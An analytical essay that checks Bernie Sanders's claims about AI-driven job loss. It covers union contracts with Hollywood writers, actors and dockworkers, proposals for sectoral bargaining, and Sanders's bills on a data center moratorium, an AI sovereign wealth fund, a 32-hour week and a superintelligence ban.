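Sanders quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as predicting that AI will fully automate most white-collar work in 12 to 18 months. Suleyman gave that timetable in an interview with the Financial Times, but he was talking about tasks. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he listed lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, then predicted that "most of those tasks" would be automated. Fortune (2026) reported the interview in mid-February, so the 18 months end in about August 2027. Suleyman's division also sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office workers.

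The difference between tasks and work matters for employment. An accountant whose software prepares every tax return may still have to question clients about missing income and answer for mistakes. With the software, she might handle twice as many clients, or her firm might need half as many accountants. Palagashvili was right to tell the committee that automating a task "should not be treated as equivalent to job loss", but jobs may still be lost.

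AI has become much more capable than the chatbots that drafted emails and got facts wrong. As of late 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Far fewer experienced programmers have lost their jobs so far than AI's capability alone would suggest. A company has to connect an AI agent to its own records, decide what the agent may do without permission and find someone to check the results. In law or medicine, a licensed person has to take responsibility. Lower prices can also increase demand. If software costs half as much to write, customers may order more than twice as much, and the company may need more programmers. When a company needs fewer people, it often begins by leaving vacancies unfilled, so the effect can take years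 to appear in layoffs.

About half of American workers now use AI in some way, but that includes everything from asking a chatbot to tidy up a report to handing over a company's entire customer service. Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year when workplace use was widespread enough to affect graduates' unemployment. Stable employment up to 2026 is therefore weak evidence about employment in 2030. Most of the data come from years when AI agents were much less capable, and employers are still working out how to use the current ones.

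### Driving

Sanders describes riding through San Francisco in a Waymo car without a driver. He writes that Waymo already operates in 10 major cities and that driverless trucks are traveling on Texas highways. He thinks millions of truck, bus, taxi and rideshare drivers will likely lose their jobs within a decade if nobody intervenes.

AI's ability to do the work leads to job loss much more directly in driving than in an office. Once a taxi can drive itself everywhere its passengers want to go, the company doesn't need a driver, though it still needs people to clean and repair the cars. According to the staff report, some driverless truck companies advertise their product as a way to eliminate the "problem" of higher driver wages, which closely fits Sanders's argument about motive.

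But driverless vehicles spread more slowly than software, because someone has to build each one and states have to allow it on their roads. A truck driver may drive for 11 hours before a long rest, while a driverless truck can run for most of the day, so perhaps 500,000 driverless trucks could do the work of a million drivers. To build that many in ten years, manufacturers would have to make 50,000 a year, equal to about a quarter of the roughly 200,000 heavy trucks the United States buys annually. That is possible, but very fast for a technology that has only just reached the highway. Many drivers also load, unload and deal with customers.

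The studies of young workers are little help in judging Sanders's claim about driving. The exposure ratings in the Stanford study measure what language models can do, so driving gets a low score however good Waymo becomes. Most Uber drivers are independent contractors, so they don't appear in payroll data. If robotaxis halved their earnings, the loss might not show up in the ADP figures or the unemployment rate. Ramírez and colleagues expect jobs to decline in transportation and logistics, among other areas, but for now his claim is a plausible forecast without much employment data for or against it.

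### Warehouses and factories

In the same op-ed, Sanders accuses Jeff Bezos of "replacing the 600,000 workers in his Amazon warehouses with robots". He gives no source, but the number probably comes from internal Amazon documents that The New York Times reported on in October 2025. According to those documents, Amazon hoped robots would let it sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, and so avoid hiring more than 600,000 people. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. If Sanders got the figure from these documents, he misdescribes it, because it refers to future hires Amazon hoped to avoid rather than current workers.

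Turnover in Amazon's warehouses has been so high that the company could shrink its workforce very quickly without layoffs, just by not replacing people who leave. For someone who needs a job near a warehouse, the result could be much the same as if Amazon had laid people off.

In an earlier op-ed, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, Sanders (2025) wrote that Amazon had more than a million robots in its warehouses and had laid off 27,000 workers since 2022. The layoffs mainly affected office staff, although readers could easily think that the robots had replaced those workers. Amazon's American workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, even as the company added robots, because its sales grew so fast. The plans in the Times suggest that Amazon expects to need far fewer additional workers as it grows in the future.

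Sanders is less consistent about factories. In the 2025 op-ed he said that millions of good jobs in factories, warehouses and restaurants "could disappear" in the next ten years unless the country acts. At the press conference on 16 April he again suggested that AI could wipe out jobs in manufacturing, transportation, engineering, accounting and law, according to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. But in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders has launched a war against AI and robotics*, he said "Millions of manufacturing jobs — GONE," as if the jobs had already disappeared.

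Sanders's evidence is mostly about what two billionaires want to do. Bezos wants to raise $100 billion to buy companies and automate their factories. That is about $8,000 for each of the country's roughly 12 million factory workers, and it would have to cover the purchases as well as the automation. So the fund could transform some companies but not American manufacturing as a whole. Musk wants Tesla to build a million robots a year, but a production target doesn't show that the robots will be both cheap enough and good enough at the work to replace people.

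Sanders has a better argument about the factories that politicians in both parties want to bring back to the United States. He wrote that new factories won't help workers much if robots do the jobs. Fuller mentions "lights out" factories, which have so few people inside that they don't need lighting. A company that builds a new plant can design it around machines from the start and has no workers to lay off, so a region could get its factory back and gain very few jobs.

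## Can stronger unions change what AI does to workers?

Strong unions have already changed how some employers use AI and automation. Since 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors and the dockworkers of the East and Gulf Coasts have won contracts that let employers introduce some technology only if they provide pay or jobs, or get a person's consent. But these workers belong to old, well-organized unions and can shut down an industry by walking out. Most office workers in jobs highly exposed to AI have no union.

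### What a union can ask for

For example, an AI system might let 60 people at an insurance office handle the claims that now take 100. Without a union, the company can buy the system, lay off 40 people and keep the savings. A union could ask for notice and a trial period before the purchase, retraining for other jobs, limits on using the system to time each person's work, or a promise of no layoffs. Even with that promise, the company could shrink the office by not replacing people who leave, which would mean no jobs there for new applicants. If a tenth of the staff left each year, the office would get down to 60 people in about five years.

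The union could also ask for a share of the savings. If each claims handler costs $60,000 a year, the company would eventually save $2.4 million a year. Half of that would pay for a $20,000 raise for each of the remaining 60 handlers. For less than half, the company could hire 15 more people and give all 75 a four-day week at full pay, which is close to what Sanders means by shorter hours.

Some of these demands may help the company. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, argues that workers are in the best position to see how AI affects their jobs, and a claims handler will often know which cases the system gets wrong. But a company will usually agree to expensive demands only if refusing would cost it more.

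### When an employer has to bargain over technology

The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that the NLRB enforces, requires a unionized employer to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. It is unclear whether this duty covers a decision to automate. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, because the same work continued in the same plant. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that a company could close part of its business without bargaining over the decision, though it still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay and transfers. In a footnote to the 1981 ruling, the Court left the question of automation open.

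The claims office could fall under either ruling. The union would say the company was replacing its staff to save on labor, as in *Fibreboard*. The company would say buying the system was an investment decision about how to run its business. The company would have a weaker case if it also used the system to watch employees, since the NLRB ruled in 1997 that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

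Even a clear duty to bargain would not give the union a veto. If the two sides negotiate in good faith and reach a deadlock, the employer can generally go ahead with its last offer. In many contracts, the union has also agreed to a "management rights" clause that lets the employer make certain decisions alone. If an employer illegally refuses to bargain over the effects of a decision, the usual remedy may be as little as two weeks' pay for each affected worker.

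Workers who have won an election but not a contract have some protection, because their employer must bargain before changing their working conditions. In principle, workers at REI's eleven unionized stores already have a say over some new technology. Nonunion workers have no right to bargain. In Britain, the think tank IPPR wants the government to make employers disclose their use of AI to all employees and consult or even negotiate with them about it.

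### Hollywood's writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The union feared that a studio would have a chatbot produce a bad script and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI is not a writer and its output is not "literary material", so a writer who gets an AI-generated screenplay is treated and paid as the first writer. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. It cannot require writers to use AI, but they may use it if the studio agrees. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these terms.

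The contract lets studios generate scripts with AI but removes much of the financial reason to do so, as long as they still need a writer to make the script usable. If AI could write a finished screenplay that audiences liked, a rule about the writer's fee would protect the writer much less.

The two sides did not settle in 2023 whether AI companies could train their models on writers' scripts. The union reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law prohibited such training. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios demanding that they act against what it considered theft, and its magazine, Written By, urged them to "come off the sidelines".

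The 2026 contract keeps all the 2023 terms and adds a modest one about training. If a studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but has no right to refuse the license or receive a share. Health care was a bigger priority in these negotiations, and WGA expects the changes to bring its health fund at least $321 million more over four years. WGA (2026) announced in April that writers had approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

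Writers have lost work since 2023 despite the AI terms, because studios have been making fewer shows. There is little sign that AI caused this, and a clause about AI could not have prevented it.

### Hollywood's actors

AI can replace actors more directly, because a studio can copy a particular person's face and voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and won rules on consent and pay for these "digital replicas". Only 78 percent of those voting approved the contract, and AI was one of the main complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023). Screen Daily reported that the 2026 contract passed with 91.4 percent of the vote.

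The new contract closes several gaps in the old one. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the contract protects these replicas the same way as scanned ones. From July 2027, a studio will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. If a studio uses a replica that the actor already had, it must pay at least the daily minimum for a live performance. These details are from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

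The most contested rules concern "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but are not copies of anyone identifiable. Since 2023, studios have had to notify the union and bargain before using one in place of an actor. In 2026 they also agreed that they "do not intend" to do so unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film. The result has to be better than they could achieve with a live actor or a replica of one, so being cheaper is presumably not enough.

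Union leaders told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that these terms would keep the use of AI actors minimal. They may be right, but the wording is loose enough that a producer can always claim a synthetic does something an actor could not. The penalty is probably the better protection, because the union can take violations to an arbitrator and seek more than the wages a human actor would have earned, so a studio cannot simply break the rule and pay those wages. The contract took effect in July 2026, and no arbitrator seems to have interpreted the phrase yet.

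### The East and Gulf Coast ports

The dockworkers' contract covers physical machines and has clearer rules about jobs. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024 and shut down container shipping from Maine to Texas. Members approved a six-year contract the following February with nearly 99 percent in favor, according to Fortune (2025). The contract raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63.

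The union's president, Harold Daggett, said the contract gave "full protections against automation", according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. This is an exaggeration, because the contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", but allows partial automation. Supply Chain Dive reported that employers must also consult the union much earlier, before they buy equipment or software. If the two sides cannot agree on a new technology, an arbitrator decides.

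At a semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes make part of each movement by themselves and workers watching video screens lift and place the containers, so one worker can handle several cranes. The longshore contract requires employers to add one job for every semi-automated crane, including cranes they already have. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that this is fewer people than a conventional crane needs, and that in New Jersey the new workers maintain the cranes instead of operating them. The contract has hardly stopped the technology, since the Port of Virginia was planning to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116.

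Dockworkers also share unusually directly in the gains from technology. Since 1960 they have received "container royalties", payments based on the tonnage they handle, to make up for the work they lost when containers replaced loose cargo. Under the new contract, employers no longer keep half the royalties above a certain tonnage. According to Labor Notes, workers at busy ports could get tens of thousands of dollars more a year. The union takes 10 percent of royalties in dues but only 0.9 percent of ordinary pay, so it has a financial interest in busy ports even if they employ fewer people.

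West Coast dockworkers, who have a separate union, accepted much more automation in earlier contracts, and ports there now have cranes and trucks that run without operators. When the union later tried to offset those concessions, it won guaranteed numbers of mechanics at automated terminals but failed to get larger crews for some equipment at conventional ones, according to S&P Global. So unions can limit automation more easily before it is installed than afterward.

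### Hotels, games and newsrooms

Outside Hollywood and the ports, unions have mostly won notice, consent and compensation. In 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service for hotel workers who lose their jobs to technology. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA extended its consent and pay rules to commercials and, after a strike of nearly a year, to video games. ZeniMax, a game studio owned by Microsoft, has to tell the union when its use of AI may affect members' work.

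A case at Politico shows that such clauses can be enforced. Politico's contract with its journalists required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would significantly affect their work, and human oversight of AI used to gather news. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with two AI products, one of which published live summaries of political events. In a nonunion newsroom, management would not have had to answer the same complaints.

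### What happens to jobs when unions meet automation

Most AI clauses are less than four years old, and no study seems to have measured their effect on employment. The closest evidence concerns industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American regions whose industries adopted robots at different speeds between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent.

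Robots did less harm to workers in Germany. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied regions there from 1994 to 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Factories lost jobs, but business services gained about as many. Factory workers exposed to robots were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The loss of factory jobs came entirely from factories hiring fewer young people. Productivity rose, but workers' share of income fell.

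German workers have stronger unions than Americans do. Many also elect works councils, which employers must consult on major changes and which can block some kinds of monitoring. This may explain why the workers who were already there did so well. But German factories' exports were also booming, and the study does not isolate the effect of unions or works councils.

Worker representation does not necessarily discourage new technology. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) surveyed data from more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology. In Germany, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found less digital technology overall in workplaces with works councils, but more of it where the work was physically demanding. One possible explanation is that workers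 welcome machines that reduce physical strain more readily than ones that take over the interesting part of the job.

Employers may also automate to escape unions, which would be a less comforting explanation for the European results. Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, compared countries and found that those with more labor-friendly institutions invested more in robots, especially in industries where a company has to sink a lot of money into a plant before it earns anything. Strikes are particularly costly to such companies, so they have an extra reason to automate.

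Higher wages can have a similar effect. In *People versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) studied increases in the American minimum wage from 1980 to 2015 and found that when the minimum rose by $1, the share of less-skilled workers' jobs that were automatable fell by about 0.4 percentage points. That effect is small, and union contracts, unlike minimum wages, can restrict automation as well as raise pay. The dockworkers' contract does both, but their 62 percent raise will give port owners an even stronger reason to want full automation when the contract runs out.

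On this evidence, unions are better at protecting people who already have jobs than at preserving the number of jobs. They may also speed up automation where they raise labor costs without controlling how employers respond.

### What contracts cannot easily reach

The clearest sign of harm from AI so far is weaker hiring of young workers. This is a problem for Sanders's argument, because young people who can't get interviews have no union to file grievances for them.

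A union can respond to this by negotiating over positions as well as the people in them. Under the dockworkers' rule of one job per crane, for example, someone must fill the job even after the current worker retires. The writers' contract likewise sets a minimum number of writers for many television shows. Employers dislike such rules because they can mean paying for work that nobody needs, and a company with too many required positions may lose business to one that has none.

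Few workers exposed to AI can negotiate either kind of protection. In finance, for instance, fewer than one worker in 100 belongs to a union. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organize where "AI exposure is highest and union density is lowest". That is sensible advice, but it means starting in offices where unions have the least experience.

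AI can also weaken strikes. If an AI system can handle claims, a company loses little when its claims handlers walk out. According to Labor Notes, port employers want automation partly for this reason. The actors' 2026 contract bars studios from using a performer's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. But that clause does not help programmers or accountants, because their employers would not need a copy of any particular person to replace them.

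The writers', actors' and dockworkers' contracts all expire between May and September 2030. Employers will probably have far better AI by then than they did in 2023, when a chatbot could not replace a striking writer. These unions may therefore have less leverage to defend their rules than they had when they won them.

At Sanders's press conference on 16 April, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), objected to bargaining over AI "contract by contract" when, she said, it was a seismic national issue. The AFT reported that all the speakers considered AI too big to leave to billionaires, individual employers or "piecemeal contract fights". Weingarten has good reason to be impatient, since dozens of her union's units don't yet have a first contract that could include an AI clause. Still, a contract can cover details that a national law would probably miss,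 such as who maintains a crane in Bayonne.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

One way around the problem is sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate standards for an entire industry or region. The agreement applies to every employer there, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains. If all insurers had to retrain staff before automating claims, none could undercut the others by skipping the retraining. Clerks at nonunion insurers and people hired the following year would have the same protection.

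In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argued that even high union density is sometimes not enough to protect workers when technology changes. In November, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, by Patrick Oakford, proposed sectoral bargaining and industry standard boards to give workers more power over AI.

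States can currently do little about sectoral bargaining. The National Labor Relations Act does not expressly bar them from regulating collective bargaining, but courts have long interpreted it as doing so, according to OnLabor's *Labor Day 2.0*. Oakford wants Congress to lift this bar, known as preemption, for bargaining with groups of employers over AI and related technologies.

Industry standard boards are public bodies on which workers, employers and usually the government have seats. They recommend or set minimum standards for an industry, which may include pay. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* favors a version that also covers the use of technology. Nevada has a board for home care and Seattle has one for domestic workers. In Detroit, 150 workers in an industry can petition for one. Federal law allows such boards if states design them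 correctly, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) at Harvard. But many can only make recommendations, and a board has no members who can strike if the government ignores it.

Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, made the most serious objection to loosening preemption in an OnLabor essay in September 2026, before Oakford's proposal came out. Preemption also stops hostile states from passing laws against unions, and Republicans fully control more states than Democrats do, with more people living in them. She worries about workers at places like Volkswagen's plant in Tennessee, who unionized under federal law. She argues that even friendly states may not enact pro-union laws, because companies will spend heavily to defeat them, and the governors of Virginia, Colorado and California had recently vetoed pro-union bills.

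Oakford's proposal avoids some of this danger because it is limited to technology. If Congress drafted it carefully, a state hostile to unions could decline to create sectoral bargaining but could not use the exception to weaken existing unions. But it is hard to say where bargaining over technology would stop. At the claims office, the union would want to discuss staffing, pay and hours along with the AI system.

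Rhinehart would prefer a federal law requiring the NLRB to grant unions' requests to bargain with several employers together, unless an employer could show that this was impossible. That would build on contracts unions already have. Like Oakford's plan, it would have to pass Congress, which has repeatedly blocked less ambitious labor bills.

Some critics on the left think sectoral, or industry-wide, bargaining does little for workers who have not first built enough power to threaten employers. The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* argues that workers in Germany and Sweden won their standards by building that power, and that those standards are now eroding even with sectoral bargaining in place. On this view, an organization like Union Now, which helps people organize, is more useful than a new bargaining system.

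On the other side, *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* argues that courts should more often strike down state standards meant to fill perceived gaps in federal labor law. Employers could also reasonably object that a single rule on AI would suit a national insurer but burden a firm with six employees. If a board raised pay without limiting automation, some companies would probably automate sooner.

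### What unions have won from the states

Massachusetts is now trying sectoral bargaining with Uber and Lyft drivers. Federal labor law does not cover the drivers because the companies treat them as independent contractors, so the state is free to act. Under a law voters approved in 2024, a union needs signatures from a quarter of active drivers, half the share Delta's flight attendants must collect. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) reports that 70,000 workers won a union this way in spring 2026. The union can now bargain over pay and over the apps that assign drivers their trips. But a contract with Uber and Lyft would not bind Waymo, whose cars are the bigger threat to the drivers' jobs.

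In July 2026, the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) published a model law for states that want to extend sectoral bargaining to other workers not covered by federal labor law. A state could also pass it as a "trigger law", which would cover more workers if federal labor law stopped applying to them. California and New York have already passed a different kind of trigger law, meant to let the state take over some of the NLRB's work if the board fails to act, but federal judges have blocked most of both laws.

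Unions have more legal room to seek state rules on AI itself, because a state can generally set minimum standards for all workers, unionized or not. In 2025, California's legislature passed a union-backed bill to stop employers from letting software fire people without human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would impose broad notice requirements on businesses using even harmless tools. Labor leaders from Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina later joined the California federation at a press conference in Sacramento to demand state action, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*.

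At the end of August 2026, California's legislature passed a narrower bill that would ban employers from using AI to monitor workers' emotional states. It would protect a nonunion call-center worker from software that rates how cheerful she sounds, but it would not stop her employer from replacing her with a chatbot. A bill that banned such replacements would face far more opposition.

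## What does Sanders want Congress to do about AI, and do unions agree?

Sanders wants Congress to take half the stock of the largest AI companies for the public, shorten the working week, ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and halt the construction of AI data centers until workers have legal protection. Union leaders broadly share his aim of protecting workers, but not all of them are as keen to halt construction, and unions whose members build data centers have good reason to oppose it.

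On 16 April 2026, four days after the rally, Sanders held a press conference on Capitol Hill with the heads of six labor organizations. The AFT lists them as Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers (UAW), Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, Jamie Brown of National Nurses United, Sara Nelson and Randi Weingarten. Sanders said that Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and other very rich men wanted to replace human workers, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. Shapero reported that he also conceded that AI and robotics had "some positive things" to offer and asked how the country could use them to improve people's lives.

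Fain compared AI to the NAFTA trade agreement. The Miami Herald reported him as saying that NAFTA had destroyed millions of jobs "on false promises of shared prosperity", and that the promised retraining had not made up for the losses. He called AI "a nonstarter" if it was going to eliminate the jobs that trade deals had left.

NAFTA alone probably did not eliminate millions of jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a longtime critic of the agreement, estimated that trade with Mexico had eliminated about 680,000 jobs by 2010, and many economists think the net effect was smaller. The total reaches the millions if it includes later competition from China. Fain's claim about who was harmed is better supported, because the losses were heavily concentrated in certain factory towns and government help rarely made up for them.

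Labor's task is also harder this time because companies can adopt AI without Congress's approval, so the technology goes ahead if Congress does nothing. NAFTA needed a vote in Congress, so unions could try to defeat it, and they came fairly close in 1993.

### The data center moratorium

Sanders's first bill would reverse that default. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on 25 March 2026, three weeks before the press conference. It would bar AI companies from expanding their data centers until Congress passed protections for workers and the public, which would give the companies a reason to want those protections passed.

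The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, as Sanders introduced it in the Senate, is broader than the pause on new data centers that news reports usually described. It would also stop upgrades to existing data centers and construction already under way. The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, if they have the dense racks of servers or the liquid cooling typical of AI. The largest AI data centers now planned would use at least 50 times as much power.

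To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet three sets of conditions:

- The federal government reviews AI products and approves them before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and through a public share of the companies' wealth.
- Future data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. The communities affected can reject them, and the centers create union jobs at prevailing wages.

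One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The moratorium has no time limit, and its condition on jobs is very demanding. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*, based partly on an interview with Sanders, reports that he is not calling for a policy under which no American loses a job to AI. But a law that "ensures" policies to prevent displacement could be read as requiring almost exactly that. A promise of income and retraining for displaced workers would be easier to pass and closer to what he describes in interviews.

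The main objection is that a pause would sacrifice economic growth and help China. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. He was not writing about Sanders's bill, and he thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have led to more growth elsewhere. Even so, a sudden halt to construction would probably slow the economy sharply, and construction workers and equipment makers would be affected first.

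Sanders's answer on China is to ban American companies from exporting chips or other computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. His Senate office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that this would stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs. The ban would slow many countries down, since so many AI developers depend on American chip designs. But China also makes AI chips, and Chinese companies could keep building with those while American companies waited for Congress.

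The same announcement quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of slowing down. Both said they would favor it if other countries slowed down too. That is an argument for an international agreement, which the bill doesn't provide. Sanders has separately called for working with China on AI safety.

The bill has not come close to passing. On the day it was announced, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), said it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez did not introduce the House version until 24 June, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors. The New Republic wrote that Sanders was mainly trying to start a conversation.

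By that standard he has done well. More than 100 communities had adopted their own moratoriums by March, according to his office. Voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in the November midterms, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) in Newsweek. Much of this opposition began before Sanders took up the issue, and electricity bills and noise are easier to campaign on locally than the future of work.

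### Half the stock of the largest AI companies

Sanders's second bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (introduced on 18 June 2026), would put half of each large AI company into a public fund. He argues that AI companies built their products from books, songs, journalism and computer code that millions of other people wrote, so the public should own part of the result.

The companies would pay this one-time tax in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robots or very large AI models. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business first, and the fund would own half of only the AI business. The official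 summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gives companies 90 days to do this. That seems far too short for a company like Google, which uses AI in almost everything it sells.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimated that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right if the fund holds $7 trillion and pays out 5 percent a year. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people.

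The source of the cash is much less clear. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, pointed out that many of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. Fast-growing technology companies usually pay small dividends or none. The fund could sell shares instead, but that would shrink the public's stake. Congress would also have to approve the payments each year and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

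When reporters asked about the lack of profits, Sanders said the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." That is true of the government's budget, but many Americans own these companies through pension funds and retirement accounts and would lose half of that stake on the first day. For a worker with a large retirement account, $1,000 a year might not make up for the loss.

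The fund is also meant to give the public some control. A seven-member commission, with one labor representative, would vote the shares and choose as many members of each company's board as the shares allowed. These board members could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. In principle they could oppose a plan to replace a company's customer service staff with AI, though with half the votes they could block decisions more easily than make them.

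The commission might not stay independent for long. Under the bill, a president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a president could probably dismiss commissioners who disobeyed him. He would then have great influence over half the votes in every major AI company. Sanders designed the fund to take power from a few billionaires, so this risk seems to me more serious than the missing dividends.

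Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders in June and told him he agreed with public ownership but not with a 50 percent stake. President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies. But the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it and does not appear to have advanced since.

The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, attacked the plan from the left in *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026), calling it a bailout that would tie the government to the companies' inflated share prices. The bill came out six days later and answers part of this criticism by forbidding the use of the fund to rescue a failing AI company. But Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and politicians would have more reason to do so if every voter got a yearly check that depended on AI share prices.

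### A 32-hour week

On 8 September Sanders and Representative Mark Takano of California announced they were reintroducing the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano first proposed in 2021. They want workers to get some time back if AI lets them produce more in less time.

The bill would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32, in steps over about four years, according to Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*. Employers would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. People could still work 40 hours a week, and employers could not cut anyone's weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

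A warehouse worker who earns $20 an hour makes $800 in a 40-hour week. Under the bill, her employer could cut her week to 32 hours and still pay her $800, which would raise the cost of each hour by 25 percent. Or it could keep her at 40 hours and pay time and a half for the last eight, which would cost at least $880. Many employers would probably choose the second option, especially if they had trouble finding staff. Their workers would get a raise of about 10 percent instead of a shorter week.

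Restaurants and nursing homes would find either option expensive, because AI has so far done little to help a cook or a nursing aide do more work in an hour. Employers that can automate would have another reason to do so. Sataua cites an estimate by the sociologist Juliet Schor, who supports shorter hours, that AI could allow 35 million workers, or 28 percent of the workforce, to move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Even by that estimate, AI would not cover the cost of a shorter week everywhere.

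Sanders and Takano reply that workers are already owed the time, because productivity has grown much faster than pay. Takano's office, in *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), says productivity has risen 93 percent since 1979 and wages 34 percent. Sanders's release, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, repeats his claim that wages have fallen since 1973. Takano's figures are safer to quote and still support the argument.

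A bigger weakness is that the bill covers only "nonexempt" employees, those already entitled to overtime pay. Most lawyers, accountants and programmers are exempt, so the bill would help call-center workers but leave out much of the office workforce that Sanders says AI is about to replace.

Of the four bills, the one for a 32-hour week has the widest union support. The AFL-CIO, the UAW, the flight attendants, National Nurses United, the service employees' union SEIU and the food and commercial workers all endorsed it. A federal law would give UAW members the 32-hour week they demanded from the Detroit carmakers in 2023 but could not win by striking.

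### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders's most ambitious bill is mostly about safety. He announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk,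 means they would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

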